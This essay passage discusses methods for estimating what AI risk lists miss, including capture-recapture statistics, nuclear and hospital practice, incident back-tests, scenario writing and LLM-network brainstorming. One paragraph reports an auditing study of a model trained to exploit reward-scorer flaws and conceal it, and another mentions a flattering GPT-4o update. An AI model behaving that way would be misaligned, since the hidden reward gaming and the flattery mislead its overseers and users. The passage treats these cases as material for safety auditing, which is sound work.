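1. The number of risks found once should be λ times the number never found.
2. The number found twice should be λ/2 times the number found once.
3. In the example, 9 is λ/2 times 12, so λ is 1.5.
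4. The 12 risks found once should therefore be 1.5 times the number never found, which makes that number 8.

Some risks are much harder to find than others, so the number never found is probably higher than the Chao1 estimate. Statisticians therefore treat that estimate as a minimum.

### Why neither formula works well for AI risks

People who write lists of AI risks read each other's work, so their lists, unlike two catches of fish, may not be independent. Suppose the second team reads the first team's report and replaces its own ten original risks with ten copied from that report. All 30 of its risks now appear on the first list, and the estimate becomes 40 × 30 / 30 = 40. The teams have found 40 risks between them, so the estimate implies that none are missing, even though the copying has made the search worse.

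Copying has a similar effect on Chao1. If another author copies six of the 12 risks that appeared only once, f1 falls to 6 and f2 rises to 15. The estimated total drops from 58 to about 51, so the estimated number of missing risks falls from eight to about one, even though nobody has found any of them. This matters because risk lists do borrow from each other. The categories in MIT's repository, for example, began as an adaptation of somebody else's.

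Authors who have never read each other's work can still miss the same risks. Suppose there are 100 risks, but neither team can see 40 of them because all the members trained in the same subject. Of the other 60, the first team finds two-thirds (40) and the second finds half (30), and by chance 20 appear on both lists. These are the numbers from the original example, so the formula again gives 60, and the 40 unseen risks don't affect the estimate. Chao1 has the same limitation, because a risk that nobody in the group could notice won't appear even once.

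Counting shared risks also requires deciding when two entries describe the same risk. It may be unclear, for example, whether one team's "AI-assisted fraud" matches the other's "voice cloning". In the example with 40 and 30 risks, a strict judge who found ten matches would get an estimate of 120, while a generous judge who found 25 would get 48.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the category "dangerous capabilities" overlaps with "weapons and cyberattacks", and the MIT team put each risk only in the most relevant category. So two teams that wrote about the same biological weapon but chose different categories would seem to have found different risks.

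The estimate can also be much too high when teams study different kinds of risk. For example, researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly study separate problems. If one group listed 40 risks and the other 30, with only two in common, the formula would give a total of 600, but the low overlap would mostly reflect the groups' different subjects.

The usual lists draw on the same literature, so the greater concern is copying and shared blind spots, which make a list look more complete than it is. If the formulas give a high estimate of missing risks for such lists, many risks probably are missing, unless the estimate is high only because people worded the same risks differently. An estimate near zero is weak evidence that a list is almost complete.

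A better experiment would recruit several teams from different occupations, have them work separately, and set rules in advance for deciding when two teams have listed the same risk. It would still estimate only the number of risks that people like them could find at that time. Fish in a pond are also easier to count because the population changes little between two catches, whereas a new AI product can create a risk after the first team has finished.

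### Software defects and hospital errors

Capture-recapture has had a fairer test in software, where researchers can compare its estimates with what is known about a document's defects. Briand, El Emam and colleagues made this comparison in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were much too low.

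This result is discouraging for AI risks, because software inspectors have an easier task. They all read the same document, and they can usually agree on whether something is a defect. Two groups of AI experts would have neither advantage. There are dozens of lists of AI risks, far more than four, but they borrow from each other, so 74 lists provide less evidence than 74 independent searches would.

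Hospitals have a similar problem when they try to foresee errors. In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (2009), Nada Shebl and colleagues compared two hospital teams that separately analysed what could go wrong when staff gave patients the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams described the process in much the same way, but only around a fifth of the failures they identified were on both lists.

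A hospital that had asked only one team would have had a plausible list and no sign of the failures that only the other team had thought of. The low overlap is a good reason to ask a second team, though it doesn't prove that most failures were still missing, because the teams may have described some of the same problems differently. If experienced staff list such different failures for two familiar drugs, one committee is unlikely to identify every risk of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

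### What nuclear engineers do about missing accidents

The nuclear industry has worked on this problem for half a century. In 1975 US regulators published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability that a reactor core would melt. A review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study's margins of error were certainly too narrow, but couldn't say by how much. Slovic and colleagues quote the committee's reasons, which included too little data and poor statistics.

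Those reasons to doubt the probabilities would apply even if the list of accidents were complete. But engineers had also overlooked some ways accidents could happen. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. The systems were meant to back each other up, but they depended on electrical cables that ran close together, so a single fire could reach them all. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

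Five expert reports on AI risks can all omit the same risk if they rely on the same few papers. Comparing the reports is then a weaker check for omissions than their number suggests.

Slovic and colleagues collected other kinds of accident that experts tend to overlook. Operators at Three Mile Island repeatedly misdiagnosed the problem with their reactor. The designers of the DC-10 airliner didn't realize that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but they also made people feel safe enough to build on flood plains, so the average yearly damage rose. Scientists were slow to notice harm that built up gradually, such as acid rain.

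Someone reviewing a list of AI risks could turn these into questions. How might people misunderstand the system, or take more risks because it has safeguards? Which harms would be too gradual to trigger an alarm? What do supposedly separate protections have in common? Asking about gradual harm would have pointed reviewers to emotional dependence, and asking about the system as a whole might have led them to consider what hundreds of agents could do together. But this is easy to say in hindsight, and questions this broad fit almost any accident. They can help reviewers decide where to look, but reviewers still have to find the specific risks themselves.

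In guidance first issued in 2009, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this problem "completeness uncertainty". It distinguishes between things analysts know they have left out and things nobody has thought of. Analysts can often put an upper limit on the risk from a known omission, for instance by showing that even a pessimistic estimate is small. They can't do this for an accident they haven't imagined, so the Commission relies on wide safety margins, several layers of protection and continued monitoring.

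Nuclear regulators therefore assume the list is incomplete and require protection that doesn't depend on knowing what causes an accident. A thick concrete building around a reactor is useful whichever pipe breaks. This is close to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for AI. But some AI harms have no obvious equivalent of a containment building. For example, isolating a test environment would limit many kinds of misbehaviour by an agent, but it wouldn't help a person who becomes dependent on a chatbot.

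### Checking old lists against new incidents

Another way to find gaps is to wait for harm to happen and see whether it was on the list. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, makes this possible for AI risks. A fair back-test would work like this:

1. Choose a list and use the version that existed on a particular date.
2. Collect the incidents that happened after that date.
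3. Ask people who didn't write the list to match each incident with an entry, under rules fixed in advance.
4. Count the incidents that match nothing, and look for what they have in common.

The result depends largely on the rules for deciding whether an entry matches a harm. Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 paper would count as covering a lonely user who treats a chatbot as a therapist, but not one who becomes delusional. MIT's broad heading for overreliance would cover both. A list with the single entry "harm to people" would never miss anything, so the test is useful only if entries have to be specific enough to act on.

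Researchers should also back-test old lists against a random sample of incidents from the database, or against every incident in it. Election deepfakes and job losses are famous partly because so many people predicted them, so a back-test that used only famous harms would make the lists look more complete than they were.

Even the whole database would be skewed, because it includes a harm only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and reports it. That is fairly easy with a cyberattack, but nobody files a report when a company hires fewer graduates, or when a girl never learns that her classmates have shared a fake nude of her. Back-tests are therefore good at finding missing causes of sudden, visible harm but tend to miss harm that is slow or private.

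They also reveal a gap only after something has gone wrong. Near misses can reveal one earlier. Since 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed events at working reactors to find those that could have led to serious core damage. METR's May 2026 report on misbehaving agents was a similar exercise.

### Testing without a checklist

Developers can search a model for problems nobody has specified, without waiting for incidents. Ordinary red-teaming only partly does this. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) point out in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* that automated red-teaming depends on threats somebody has defined in advance. It is good at finding technical weaknesses, such as ways around a model's safeguards, but often misses harm that comes from how different people interact with a system.

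One experiment shows that testers can sometimes find a problem without being told what to look for. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and to hide this. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong. Three teams worked it out. The fourth failed; it could talk to the model but couldn't examine its training data or internal workings.

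This is good evidence because the researchers knew the right answer. It also suggests that outside testers need more access than a chat window gives them. But somebody had planted a flaw, and the teams knew there was one to find. A developer testing a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so finding nothing could mean either that the model is fine or that the testers looked in the wrong place.

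Open-ended testing is also of little use if nobody acts on a vague result. Some OpenAI testers had doubts about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but they had no number to weigh against its good scores. Testers can find only what appears in a model's behaviour. They could have noticed the update's flattery, but testing before release could not have shown how it would affect millions of people, or whether employers would stop trusting cover letters.

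### Scenarios from the people affected

In scenario writing, researchers ask people outside the laboratory to write a short story about how a technology might affect their lives, then look through the stories for harms. These people know things that testers don't. For example, a teacher knows which homework only works if students can't cheat, and a recruiter knows what she used to learn about applicants from their cover letters.

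For *Anticipating Impacts* (2024), Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger collected scenarios about generative AI and the news from 119 people, including news readers, content producers and technology developers. The groups expected different harms, which is the main reason to ask more than one group. People writing a scenario also have to describe who does what to whom, so a scenario is more likely than a one-word answer to include a mechanism somebody could act on.

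But people's experience limits what they can imagine. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in 1962. The residents found it very hard to imagine a flood worse than any they had seen, and Kates wrote that they treated the future as "a mirror of that past". Affected people may therefore be good at foreseeing new versions of a harm they know, such as harassment with fake images, but no better than anyone else at foreseeing unprecedented harms.

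A vivid story can also make an unlikely harm seem probable. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Slovic and colleagues describe biologists who raised the remote possibility that genetically altered organisms could escape from a laboratory. Public discussion turned to increasingly frightening scenarios, and some of the biologists soon regretted raising the possibility. Scenarios can help add risks to a list, but someone has to estimate separately how likely each risk is, preferably someone who hasn't just read the scenarios.

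They are also expensive. Zhou and colleagues note that bringing together representative groups of users, regulators and marginalized people is often impractical. If such groups start with a blank page, they may spend most of their time on obvious problems, such as privacy.

### Brainstorming by networks of language models

Zhou and colleagues, who work at Nokia Bell Labs, propose that language models should do some of this work before people meet. Earlier tools usually asked one model to act as an expert, and it tended to produce plausible but generic risks. The Nokia team instead has a model play many people with different jobs and concerns:

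1. It starts with five roles, such as a developer, a user and a regulator. Each simulated person names others whom the product would affect, and these name more, until no new roles appear or the process reaches a set limit.
2. The program connects the simulated people in a network. Each one reads the risks that certain others have suggested and then adds its own.
3. The program ranks the risks by the position in the network of whoever suggested them.

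They tried this on chatbot companions. The best arrangement was a "small-world" network, in which people belong to close groups with a few links between the groups. Risks scored highest for novelty when the program favoured simulated people who connected groups that otherwise had little contact. A simulated product manager raised the risk of incompatible computer systems, and a simulated parent raised the risk that a child would rely on the chatbot and fail to develop a social life.

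To judge the results, Zhou and colleagues used 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners thought of in eight workshops. Five experts rated these risks, and the researchers matched them with the risks the programs produced. On a five-point scale, the best network scored 3.48 for novelty, about 1.1 points more than a single model and 0.5 more than a group of simulated people without a network.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers compared the programs using only the 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks that matched something the programs had produced. A risk that a program produced but no practitioner mentioned would have received no score. The experiment therefore shows that the network was better at reproducing human experts' less obvious ideas, but not whether it found anything new to them. The parent's worry got the top score for novelty, although Zhou and colleagues acknowledge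 that other researchers had already written about it.

If the practitioners' risks were a fair sample of all the risks from chatbot companions, the matching figures would mean that the programs together found about 44% of the total, by the logic of capture-recapture. The true share is probably lower, because language models learn from text by people like the practitioners. The 136 practitioner risks that the programs missed are a strong argument against replacing the workshops with software.

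A second experiment tested whether the network's suggestions help people think. Zhou and colleagues recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and divided them into 11 teams. Five teams read a report with risks from the practitioners, and six read one with the same number of risks from the network. Every team then drew a futures wheel, a diagram that shows the immediate consequences of something, the consequences of those, and then a third layer of consequences.

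| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' report | Network's report |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second layer | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third layer | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The extra risks were all in the second and third layers, where people have to think about what happens after the obvious effects. Teams with the network's report named more than twice as many social, economic and environmental harms (5.6 against 2.4 per team), the kind Tufekci says people miss. They named slightly fewer privacy and security harms.

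There were only 11 teams, so a few talkative people could account for part of the difference. No team read suggestions from a single model or started with nothing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network was necessary or whether the practitioners' report limited people's ideas. More ideas aren't necessarily better ideas, since a third-layer consequence depends on two earlier guesses being right. Because the researchers sorted the results into the MIT repository's existing categories, they would have had trouble spotting an entirely new kind of harm.

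The simulated people also vary less than their job titles suggest. A simulated parent and a simulated regulator that run on the same language model can miss the same risks. Zhou and colleagues warn that models may produce caricatures of marginalized people, and say companies must not give regulators the output as a substitute for evidence from real people.

A company could get more from the method by asking people to write their own list of risks and keeping it separate from the model's until both are finished. People might then think of risks the model hadn't suggested, and the company could learn from how much the lists overlap. Afterwards, it could give people and the model the combined list and ask them to add to it.
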